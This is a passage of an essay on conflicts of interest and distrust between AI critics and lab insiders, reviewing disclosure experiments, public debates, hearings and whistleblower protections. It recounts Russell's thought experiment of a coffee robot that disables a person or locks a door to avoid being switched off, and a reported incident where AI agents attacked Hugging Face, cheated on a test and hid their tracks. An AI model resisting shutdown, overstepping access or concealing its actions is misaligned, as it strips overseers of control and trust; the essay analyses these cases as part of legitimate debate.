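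Listeners also consider whether the speaker gains from what he says. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, attributed arguments about the courts to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that courts should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he did at least as well as the prosecutor. An executive who asks for rules on his own industry could benefit in the same way, but only with listeners who believe the rules would hurt his business, not with those who think he wants to keep out small rivals.

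Some academics worry that campaigning will damage their credibility. *Advocacy*, an interview study with 47 climate scientists, cites experiments suggesting that a climate scientist can call for widely accepted measures, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions, without losing credibility with the public. Less popular measures, such as building nuclear power stations, were an exception. If the same pattern holds for AI, a professor could probably call for safety tests on AI models without losing credibility, but might lose some by calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

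### What happened when advisers declared an interest

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to declare it, as Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind did in her interview with Palisade. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed that disclosure can backfire.

Nearly 150 students were assigned to be either estimators or advisers. The estimators saw a jar of coins briefly from a few feet away and had to guess how much money was in it, earning more for better guesses. The advisers could examine the jar closely and knew the range its value fell in. Each adviser wrote down a suggestion for an estimator.

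In one condition, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators learned about this incentive in only one of those two, and the advisers knew whether the estimators would learn of it.

| Condition | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | about $16.50 | about $14 |
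| Conflict, not declared | about $20 | about $17 |
| Conflict, declared | about $24 | about $18 |

When the conflict was declared, advisers exaggerated more, and their suggestions rose by about $4. Estimators guessed about $6 below the advice instead of $3, but this larger discount didn't fully offset the increase. Estimators earned the least when the conflict was declared, and advisers earned the most.

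Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount his advice may exaggerate to compensate. He may also feel that he no longer owes her restraint once she has been warned. The estimators had a harder problem, because they could know that an adviser wanted a high guess without knowing how much he had inflated his advice. A listener who hears a lab executive say "of course I'm biased" has the same problem.

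The experiment fits some speakers better than others. Altman's audience already knows that he runs OpenAI and has presumably discounted his statements, so he reveals nothing by declaring it. A declaration can matter more from a professor who consults for a lab, or a campaigner whose salary depends on one donor. The students were also anonymous and gave advice on a trivial matter to someone they would never meet again. Executives and campaigners speak repeatedly under their own names, and opponents can quote their old exaggerations back at them.

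### Later experiments on disclosure

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore again found that disclosure could lead advisers to exaggerate and that listeners discounted the advice too little. Showing people unbiased advice alongside the biased advice partly remedied the problem. A debate between a critic and an insider usually lacks that unbiased advice, because both speakers have an interest, and the experiment doesn't imply that the truth lies halfway between them.

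Other researchers found conditions in which disclosure helps:

- Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict in the first place. When they would have to disclose it, more of them turned it down, so that they could truthfully declare that they had none.
- Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, gave listeners the power to punish advisers at some cost to themselves. Disclosure combined with this power reduced the bias in the advice.
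- Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a duty to put the client first.

The first of these results is the most useful for public argument about AI. A rule that witnesses at a hearing must declare shares, grants and consulting fees might do little to help the audience, but it would give academics a reason not to take a lab's money beforehand. It wouldn't change a chief executive's shareholding, since he can't avoid that conflict without resigning. The third result depends on a duty that doctors have and AI researchers mostly lack, and there is no agreement on who a lab researcher's client is.

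Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser declared an interest but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation or deny the adviser his reward. The pressure fell when people could decide in private or when the disclosure came from someone else. A podcast audience should therefore feel little of it. A legislator who meets an executive face to face is more likely to feel it, and would do better to learn about the executive's interest from her own staff.

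Listeners sometimes discount claims too heavily when the speaker declares an interest. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in stated source of funding. Among the 269 doctors who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high if a drug company had paid for the trial as if the government's National Institutes of Health had. The doctors marked down rigorous industry trials as well as poor ones, though some suspicion is reasonable because a company can design a trial to suit its product.

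If people treated the labs' safety research the same way, they would discard much of the best available evidence, including evidence of danger. As in the Bayesian example of an executive's warning, a speaker's stake in the outcome is a reason to give a statement less weight, but seldom a reason to ignore it. Neither the coin jars nor the drug trials show how much less weight to give an AI company's statements.

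### What critics and insiders think of each other

There is very little systematic evidence on distrust between critics and industry insiders. The best available is the 21-point gap between university and industry experts in McClain and colleagues' survey, which covers distrust in only one direction. No survey seems to have asked staff at frontier labs whether they think critics are honest or well informed.

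The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Shafaq News' *Tech leaders debate AI safety and regulation* describes a panel in Washington in September 2026 that included J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen and staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Branch objected to relying mainly on evaluators paid by technology companies, and wanted an independent regulator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. His complaint was about the evaluators' motives, so having them declare their interest wouldn't have resolved it.

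The same month, Altman told a conference in San Francisco, "The world should trust we are going to do the right thing", the Financial Express reports. He said this was because the companies felt the magnitude of what they were doing. A critic can't use this to judge whether the companies deserve trust, because an untrustworthy executive would say it too. Altman was more persuasive when he said he wanted companies to have a culture of reporting their accidents openly, since an outsider can check whether they do.

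Insiders don't all trust one another, either. An expert at a private company told McClain and colleagues that companies bear a great deal of responsibility for AI, but doubted that this responsibility has much influence on what they pursue or how quickly they release it.

Insiders also accuse each other of ignorance. In 2017 Zuckerberg called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" irresponsible. Musk, then a co-chairman of OpenAI, replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Both men ran technology companies and had access to leading AI researchers.

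In *We need to bridge the fault line emerging in debates about AI*, Caswell, a consultant who favours using AI in news, describes a similar quarrel among journalists at a festival in Perugia in April 2025. One speaker announced a "techno-fascist regime" and another claimed that AI companies didn't want journalists to exist. Richard Socher, whose AI company sponsored the festival, suggested that some opponents of AI were protecting their pay and status. Each side attributed the other's opinion to self-interest. Caswell also had the impression that many people who sounded critical on stage, especially senior managers, were more open to AI in private, though he says he heard only a tiny and biased sample of these conversations. If he was right, the panels made the two sides look further apart than they were.

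Research on other conflicts suggests that people often misjudge their opponents' motives. *Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) found that Democrats and Republicans in the United States, and Israelis and Palestinians, thought their own group acted mainly out of love for its members and the other side mainly out of hatred. When the researchers paid Democrats and Republicans for accurate judgements of the other party, the difference shrank, so at least some of them could judge more accurately when they had a reason to try.

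A similar test of the AI debate would cost little. Lab staff and critics would anonymously give the reasons for their positions, and each group would then be paid for accurately predicting the other's answers. They might be right about each other, and some critics and executives no doubt have the motives their opponents suspect. But at present both groups make these accusations without checking them.

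## Recorded exchanges between critics and insiders

Critics and insiders have often argued in public, so there is also a record of how they treat each other face to face. The exchanges below took place between 2019 and November 2026 and include an online thread, three debates, panels, speeches, hearings and a jointly written article. They are well-known or unusually varied cases rather than a random sample, and journalists report quarrels more readily than quiet agreement, so these exchanges can show how a format helps or fails but not how often it does.

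### An argument about a coffee robot

In September 2019, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals dominate one another. LeCun posted the article on his Facebook page, where other researchers argued with him in the comments.

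In the transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with a mathematical example. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button the robot can press to switch off the person. In one version, the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the person has a 10 per cent chance of stopping it on the way. The robot's expected reward is 0.9 if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it, so it presses it, as it would if the chance of being stopped were anything above zero. Russell's point was that the robot needs only the aim of fetching coffee to do this, not hatred or a survival instinct.

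Bengio asked LeCun for his response. LeCun recognised the argument as instrumental convergence and replied that the robot would stop caring about survival once it had delivered the coffee. He said that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that people could add new safeguards if it misbehaved. He also argued that a second machine built to stop the first would win.

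A safeguard in Russell's example could be a penalty for pressing the button. If the penalty is 0.2, pressing the button is worth 0.8 and leaving it alone is worth 0.9, so the robot doesn't press it. But if the robot can also lock the kitchen door to keep the person out, and nobody thought to penalise that, it will lock the door. LeCun was right that engineers can guard against a danger they foresee, and Russell's argument matters most for dangers they don't. Russell's example proves that a machine without a survival instinct can resist being switched off, but it doesn't show how many real machines would, which was the part LeCun disputed.

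The thread did well on standing and responsiveness. Everyone wrote for himself, had time to think, and could refer to an opponent's exact words. Access hardly mattered, because both arguments were about an imaginary robot rather than Facebook's unpublished research. The Next Web (2019) reported on the thread two weeks after LeCun's article appeared, but the thread may not have helped general readers much. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, often agreed with Russell and Bengio when he later reviewed the thread, but he thought that "confusion hangs thick in the air" and that the exchange might disorient a newcomer.

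None of the main participants appears to have changed his mind during the thread. Bengio later became one of the best-known critics, but he attributed the change to the surprising abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### The Munk debate

Bengio and LeCun met again in Toronto on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series run by a charitable foundation. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute. LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. LeCun, whose employer was by then called Meta, was the only debater who worked for a frontier lab.

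Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. About forty minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. Bengio emphasised that malicious people could misuse AI, and thought machines might surpass people within 5 to 20 years. Tegmark argued that since nobody could rule out a catastrophe, humility required precautions. LeCun replied that engineers would build AI that people could control, and that good people's AI would be stronger than bad people's. Mitchell thought AI would remain less capable than people for a long time. She called the fears ungrounded speculation and said they distracted from present harms.

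LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side for nearly opposite reasons. He expected very capable machines and thought they would be safe, while she doubted that anyone would build them in the foreseeable future. Teammates in a two-team debate have no reason to question each other. Someone who voted against the motion could have agreed with either of them.

All four spoke for themselves, so the debate met the test of standing, but it was weaker on responsiveness. David Krueger, the academic who had suggested the format of the *Statement on AI Risk*, thought that Bengio and Tegmark should have made more of the companies' incentives. LeCun's case depended on companies making AI safe. Krueger argued on economic grounds that companies will do too little to prevent extinction, because prevention benefits everyone and a company that pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit. He also pointed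 to Facebook's admitted failure to act against the use of its platform in atrocities against the Rohingya, a minority in Myanmar. His argument would have addressed LeCun's main claim without anyone having to question LeCun's sincerity.

### What the Munk vote measured

Munk Debates polls the audience before and after a debate and declares the side that gained votes the winner. Before this debate, 67 per cent supported the motion, and 92 per cent said they were willing to change their minds. Support afterwards is usually reported as 61 per cent, although some accounts give a figure a few points higher. LeCun and Mitchell therefore won, even though most voters still disagreed with them.

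This scoring method favours the side that starts with fewer supporters, because its opponents have more people to lose. If 10 per cent of each camp switches sides, the motion loses 6.7 points and gains 3.3, so support falls from 67 to 63.6 per cent. If about 18 per cent of each camp switches, support falls to 61 per cent. LeCun and Mitchell could therefore have gained the whole swing without persuading a larger share of their opponents than Bengio and Tegmark did.

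The second vote was also unreliable. The voting page failed in the hall, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email, and they don't seem to have said how many did. If 40 per cent of the motion's supporters and 52 per cent of its opponents had replied, for example, support would have appeared to fall to 61 per cent without anyone changing their mind. The direction of the swing is therefore weak evidence about who argued better, and it doesn't indicate who was right.

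### How the speakers changed the subject

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Bengio and Tegmark about the motion but thought that all four speakers and the moderator kept drifting away from it. Most importantly, the speakers often argued about what governments should do, while the motion was about whether a danger exists. Byrnes gave the example that someone can think alcoholism is a serious problem and still oppose a return to Prohibition. He thought that AI was very dangerous, yet he was weakly opposed to a recent proposal to ban large training runs.

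A listener who doesn't separate the two questions may reject evidence of danger because she opposes a pause, or accept weak evidence because she already wants tighter control of technology companies.

The speakers also moved from risk to priorities. Mitchell said in her opening and closing statements that talking about extinction took attention away from misinformation and bias. Byrnes argued that even if this were true, it would have no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction. One of his readers objected that priorities matter a great deal, and that bad actors use unimportant controversies to keep people from noticing they are being exploited. Byrnes agreed that people have to make trade-offs, but pointed out that anyone who compares the two problems carefully needs to know how likely extinction is. If one person thinks the chance is 10 per cent and another thinks it is negligible,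 they will disagree about priorities until they discuss that number.

The speakers also argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes compared the situation to astronomers discovering that a giant meteor would hit the Earth in 2123, which people would call an existential threat despite the distant date. He criticised Bengio, his ally, for nearly conceding that worry makes sense only if such AI is less than twenty years away.

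Another confusion was over whether to count efforts to prevent a disaster when judging the threat. LeCun said that there was no existential threat because engineers would solve the problem, and his opponents said that people had to recognise the threat in order to solve it. Byrnes compared this to two city residents who could agree on every fact about fire but disagree about whether it is a threat. One says that it is not, because the fire brigade will put it out, and the other says that it is, which is why the city has a fire brigade.

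This last point means that risk is harder to separate from policy than Byrnes suggests. If the danger depends on what people do about it, nobody can estimate it without assuming something about policy. The motion could have avoided the problem by stating an assumption, for example that governments pass no new rules, as the question for Nate Soares's audience at Harvard did.

Byrnes also thought that Mitchell asked for evidence nobody could have. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, people would take seriously the idea that it might wipe them out, even though no tested mathematical model could give the probability. The comparison is reasonable, but Mitchell could fairly reply that everyone would be able to see the fleet, whereas she and her opponents disagreed about whether anything like it was coming.

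### A joint article by two opposing teams

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams argued for months before they wrote anything together. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a post from the AI Futures Project, lists three one-to-one debates. Kokotajlo debated Kapoor and Narayanan separately, and his colleague Eli Lifland debated Kapoor. The post also disputes six claims by Kapoor and Narayanan's team, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it was hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views.

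In November 2025, the two teams published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They restated their disagreement in terms both teams accepted and listed claims that all five writers believed, without proposing a compromise between their forecasts.

The most useful of these claims are conditional. Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. People can accept both statements whether they put the chance of strong AGI arriving by 2035 at 5 per cent or 80 per cent. The dispute is therefore mainly about when, or whether, AI will reach that level.

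Kapoor and colleagues also agree that AI's economic effects will be at least comparable to the internet's, though AI may still fail at some routine tasks in 2029. They regard alignment as unsolved, so developers can't rely on training alone to make a model safe. They oppose letting AI control critical systems by itself, and they want companies to be more open and to let independent auditors examine them. They also want governments to understand the industry well enough to notice if a lab secretly begins using AI to build ever better AI.

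The two teams could agree on these measures because they are worth having under either forecast. Audits would do little harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology and could matter greatly if it doesn't. A pause isn't on the list, probably because it would sacrifice a lot if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Whether to take drastic measures like a pause still depends on whose forecast is better.

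Co-writing the article was a demanding test of standing because every author had to accept every sentence, so nobody could misrepresent an opponent as Amodei arguably misrepresented "doomers". The article is also far more specific than the *Statement on AI Risk*. But co-authors may prefer vague claims because they are easier to agree on, and a hurried reader could mistake a list of shared opinions for agreement about the danger. Neither team appears to have changed its main forecast because of the article.

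None of the five worked for a lab when they wrote the piece. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, and Kapoor and Narayanan are academics. They could agree that secret research by a lab would be dangerous, but they could not say whether any lab was doing it.

### Yudkowsky and the anonymous director

In May 2026, Yudkowsky debated a man who said he directed an AI lab and identified himself only by his X username, often shortened to 47F. *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (Shapira, 2026) describes the terms. The challenger put $10,000 in escrow, which Yudkowsky would receive just for turning up. Both men accepted Liron Shapira as host. Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, planned to record the debate instead of streaming it, partly in case the challenger accidentally revealed his identity.

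In Shapira's view, Yudkowsky didn't need the money but wanted a challenger to show that he was serious. But someone can pay because he wants the event to happen, without wanting to debate. The challenger began by announcing that he forfeited. He then said that Yudkowsky's warnings might lead someone to attack AI researchers, that Yudkowsky didn't understand language models, and that nobody can predict the future.

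Yudkowsky condemned violence against researchers several times. He answered the argument about prediction by comparing AI to a lottery, where nobody can predict the winning number but anyone can be confident that a particular ticket will lose. He argued that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want, but that very few of the possibilities would leave people alive.

This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty always makes confidence unreasonable. The challenger could have replied that people can work out a lottery's odds from the number of tickets, but nobody knows what share of possible AIs would spare humanity. Engineers also don't pick an AI's goals at random. These are real disagreements about how training works, and the two men hardly discussed them. Instead, the challenger told viewers to ask their own AI assistants who disagreed with Yudkowsky and why.

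The debate failed the test of responsiveness, and the challenger's standing was doubtful too. Shapira didn't know who the challenger was when he announced the debate, so viewers couldn't tell whether the man ran a lab, which one it was, or what he stood to gain. Even if he had described unpublished research, they would have had no reason to believe him. Anonymity might have helped by letting an insider criticise his employer without losing his job, but newspapers that quote anonymous sources usually check who they are.

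Readers of the newsletter Defender of the Basic argued afterwards about which man had acted in bad faith. They discussed the nicknames the challenger had prepared and the steampunk costume Yudkowsky wore. One reader thought the challenger had paid so he could later accuse Yudkowsky of damaging his trade. In a livestream a few days later, Shapira said the video had about 15,000 views on YouTube and that Yudkowsky was willing to debate someone else.

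### Four estimates on The Diary of a CEO

A podcast debate that September reached many more people. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, The Diary of a CEO, hosted by the British businessman Steven Bartlett, published it on 17 September, and it passed 1.6 million views in less than a day. Bartlett had invited Soares and Roman Yampolskiy, who fear AI could cause human extinction, and two people who don't, the technology critic Ed Zitron and Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher who studies how technology affects the economy.

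Bartlett asked each guest to put his estimate of the probability of extinction in an envelope. Yampolskiy said extinction was guaranteed if anyone built a general superintelligence. Soares wrote that the chance was much more than 10 per cent. Zitron said zero, because he didn't think language models would lead to superintelligence. McAfee wrote "approximately zero" and described the risk as a rounding error. Yampolskiy's and Zitron's answers didn't directly conflict, because Yampolskiy's was conditional on someone building superintelligence and Zitron's depended on nobody doing so.

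All four accepted that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI and the outside evaluators at METR had both published reports on the attack, so on this subject the exchange came close to meeting the test of access, and the guests could argue about what the attack meant. Soares said the agents had cheated on their test and tried to cover their tracks. Zitron didn't deny this, but objected to blaming "the AI" when companies with hundreds of billions of dollars of infrastructure had let it happen. He compared the situation to a chimpanzee with a gun. Both accounts can be right, since a company may be careless precisely because its software does things it didn't expect.

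Zitron then told Soares and Yampolskiy that he disagreed with much of what they said but agreed that the companies were acting recklessly. They emphatically agreed. When Bartlett asked for his percentage again, Zitron said 1 per cent.

This change is smaller than it sounds. Zitron explained that he was thinking of human error involving chaotic software connected to critical infrastructure, not of machines with wills of their own. He seems to have included a kind of disaster he had left out before, rather than come to believe in superintelligence. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of exactly zero can never rise, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. So his first answer was either a rounded number or an answer to a narrower question.

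McAfee said that nothing in the discussion had changed his estimate, though he admitted that OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing its agents and that many people, including him, had underestimated AI's progress for years. He also thought that slowing down would lead to more deaths. He cited 40,000 road deaths a year, roughly the number in the United States, and thought self-driving cars could prevent at least 90 per cent of them.

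If a slowdown really delayed self-driving cars, the loss would be serious, at 36,000 lives a year. But Yampolskiy wanted to ban only general superintelligence and keep systems built for a single task, which would include self-driving cars. The argument is stronger against Zitron's proposal to cut the labs' computing power, though McAfee would still have to show that the cars depended on that computing power.

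The comparison also depends on how small a risk counts as a rounding error. If a year's delay led to 36,000 deaths, about 0.00045 per cent of the world's eight billion people, then on a simple count of lives the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.00045 percentage points. Using the worldwide road toll of about 1.2 million deaths a year raises that threshold to about 0.015 percentage points. McAfee may well think the risk is smaller still, but "approximately zero" is too imprecise to establish that.

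McAfee said he would change his mind and support regulation if an AI took over Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco and ran people over, and nobody could switch it off for a week or a month. Few speakers say in public what would change their minds, and he deserves credit for doing so. But such an event would be a poor early warning, because people would already be dying by the time he supported new rules. Soares could have asked whether a less destructive event would also persuade him.

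The three guests on *The Diary of a CEO* who wanted to slow AI down proposed different remedies. Zitron wanted to cut the labs' computing power and start arresting people, and Yampolskiy said he agreed with that general direction. Soares wanted an international treaty to monitor large training runs. People who disagreed completely about superintelligence still agreed about the companies' conduct. The Munk motion had given its debaters little opportunity for such agreement.

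No current lab employee took part, so nobody from OpenAI could answer the charge of recklessness. Bartlett suggested, without evidence, that chief executives talk about extinction because their staff would otherwise resign and tell the public themselves. Soares agreed, but the guests could only speculate without an executive there who might have confirmed or denied it.

### Panels and speeches with company staff

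Company staff attended the Washington panel that September where J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called for an independent regulator. Shafaq News names Mattie Zazueta from OpenAI's Global Affairs team, Ani Gevorkian, who works on responsible AI policy at Microsoft, and Jesús García-Valadez, who leads cultural communications work at Google. None of them had a research job. They could describe their companies' policies but were probably not well placed to explain why a safety test had gone wrong.

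The panel moved from public trust to the summer's incidents, then to the water and electricity that data centres use. García-Valadez warned of a "digital divide 2.0" that could leave Latino and other communities behind, and Gevorkian described Microsoft's efforts to manage its water use. These are real concerns that critics of AI's present harms would want to hear about. But Branch had asked for an independent body to examine advanced systems before companies release them. Zazueta said that OpenAI's officials were discussing a national framework with lawmakers. Shafaq News reports no answer from the companies on whether such a framework would give an outside body the power to stop a release.

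At Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, AI executives gave speeches in turn and did not debate. Each could present his own position and choose which objections to mention, so a conference like this helps insiders' standing but not critics'. A statement like Altman's, that the world should trust the companies to do the right thing, deserves a follow-up question, but the next speaker doesn't have to ask one.

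At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November, the critic Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, shared a panel with Lila Ibrahim, an executive at the frontier lab Google DeepMind, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. The panel also included Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, and Mati Staniszewski of the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face joined with 18 minutes left. The moderator, Michael Barbaro, said that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until a few hours earlier, which made him partly an insider himself.

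Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Companies could still sell access to existing models, and he would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Labs would use the time to make their models more reliable and to help secure critical infrastructure. He said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention."

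A sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Anthropic was more favourable after the bill was amended, so not every lab tried to stop it.

Hodak replied that enforcing a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Whether he is right depends largely on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city without watching ordinary people's computers. If better methods let a small group train such a model on cheap equipment, enforcement would become far more intrusive. Experts could investigate this question, which matters just as much for the treaty Soares wants. Hodak's objection was responsive because it addressed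 how the proposal would work rather than why Hendrycks had made it.

Hendrycks also accused Anthropic of having no safety plan. Google DeepMind had someone on the panel who could speak for it, but nobody there worked at Anthropic.

### Hearings where executives had to answer

A congressional hearing differs from a panel discussion because lying to Congress is a crime and senators can keep questioning a witness. In May 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks companies exaggerate AI's abilities and neglect its dangers.

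Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman responded on that subject. Marcus then told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and that they should find out. When Blumenthal returned to the question, Altman said he feared the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

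Altman still didn't mention extinction, although he signed the *Statement on AI Risk* two weeks later. But he came closer to answering because Marcus, a critic on the same panel, noticed that he hadn't, and a senator had the authority to ask again. If Marcus had made the point on a podcast, Altman could have changed the subject or declined to appear.

When the Senate's commerce committee questioned Altman in May 2025, the other witnesses were Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. All four came from companies that gain from AI's growth. In 2023, Altman had proposed an agency to license powerful models. He now said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing them would be disastrous for America's lead. People may change their minds for good reasons, and anyone can compare the two statements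 in the record. Marcus had testified as a critic in 2023, but this time there was no critic at the witness table to point out the contrast.

Hearings have their own weaknesses. Senators usually question witnesses in turns of about five minutes, and many spend part of their turn making speeches. They also depend on their staff to know what to ask. An executive under oath must not lie but may answer vaguely, and a senator who knows little about the subject may accept the answer.

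### How the formats compare

| Exchange | Current staff of an AI company | Who could press for an answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook thread, 2019 | LeCun | The other participants | No apparent change |
| Senate hearing, 2023 | Altman, Montgomery | Senators, prompted by a critic | Altman gave a fuller answer |
| Munk debate, 2023 | LeCun | Opponents and moderator | A small, unreliable swing against the motion |
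| Senate hearing, 2025 | Altman, Smith | Senators | Altman stated a new position on licensing |
| Joint article, 2025 | None | The co-authors | The teams agreed on a list of claims |
| Yudkowsky debate, 2026 | One, by his own account | Opponent and host | No apparent change |
| *The Diary of a CEO*, 2026 | None | Host and other guests | Zitron went from 0 to 1% |
| Washington panel, 2026 | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google staff | The other panellists | No reported change |
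| Dreamforce speeches | Executives | No opposing speaker | No reported change |
| DealBook panel, 2026 | Ibrahim, Staniszewski | Moderator and other panellists | No reported change |

Two of the most productive exchanges, the joint article and *The Diary of a CEO*, included no current lab employee. This comparison can't establish that insiders make a discussion worse, because companies choose which invitations to accept and may prefer events where they expect gentle questions. People who agree to write an article with their opponents are also unusually willing to compromise, whoever employs them.

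LeCun answered Russell's argument in detail in the 2019 thread while working for Facebook, which is evidence that insiders sometimes engage with critics. However, he was a scientist discussing a general question, and nothing he said about a coffee robot could embarrass his employer. A spokesperson who has to explain a failed test is in a much harder position.

Writing seems to help opponents answer each other, because they can check what the other person said and take time to reply. The written exchanges also had no audience waiting to see who won. But executives can decline to take part in a written exchange, while a committee can sometimes force them to appear at a hearing. A committee could combine the two by having a critic and a company answer each other's questions in writing, then using the hearing to ask about whatever either had avoided.

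## What insiders may say and what outsiders can check

A Senate committee can make a chief executive answer questions, but few frontier lab employees ever testify. Contracts and the fear of losing their jobs limit what they say in public. Outsiders who want to contradict a company usually need records that only the company has. A moderator can do little about these limits once a debate has begun.

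### What OpenAI's staff had to promise

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity, some of them signed by Altman.

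Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. The old terms still matter for interpreting the debates of 2023, when few former employees criticised OpenAI. By Milgrom's argument, their silence suggests that they had little to criticise only if they were free to speak.

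Ordinary confidentiality agreements stayed in force. In June 2024, thirteen insiders published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that criticised the companies' financial incentives. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The group pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

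The signatories asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed, and publication cannot be undone. The signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets while they had an adequate way to report concerns.

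### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, which Amodei cited in his reply to Sacks, has protected lab employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

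SB 53's protection applies to reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. It does not cover an employee who tells a journalist or describes the danger on a podcast. So the law may help officials learn about a danger without helping the audience of a debate, unless the officials publish what they learn.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees and stop companies from making staff sign away their rights. It doesn't seem to have become law.

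### A resignation and a petition

Neither law was written for someone like Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic voluntarily and took his warning directly to the public. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its stock. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so that stake doesn't obviously explain his warning.

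His post, which had more than 115 million views, said little about what had happened inside Anthropic, and he later said that he had not personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead. He was concerned about where competition would lead. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Outsiders can assess this causal claim as well as he can.

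Coxon had inside knowledge of his colleagues' opinions. According to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, but admit their fears in private. If that is true, insiders sound less worried in debates than they are.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger kept his job, which is some evidence that senior Anthropic staff can say alarming things under their own names.

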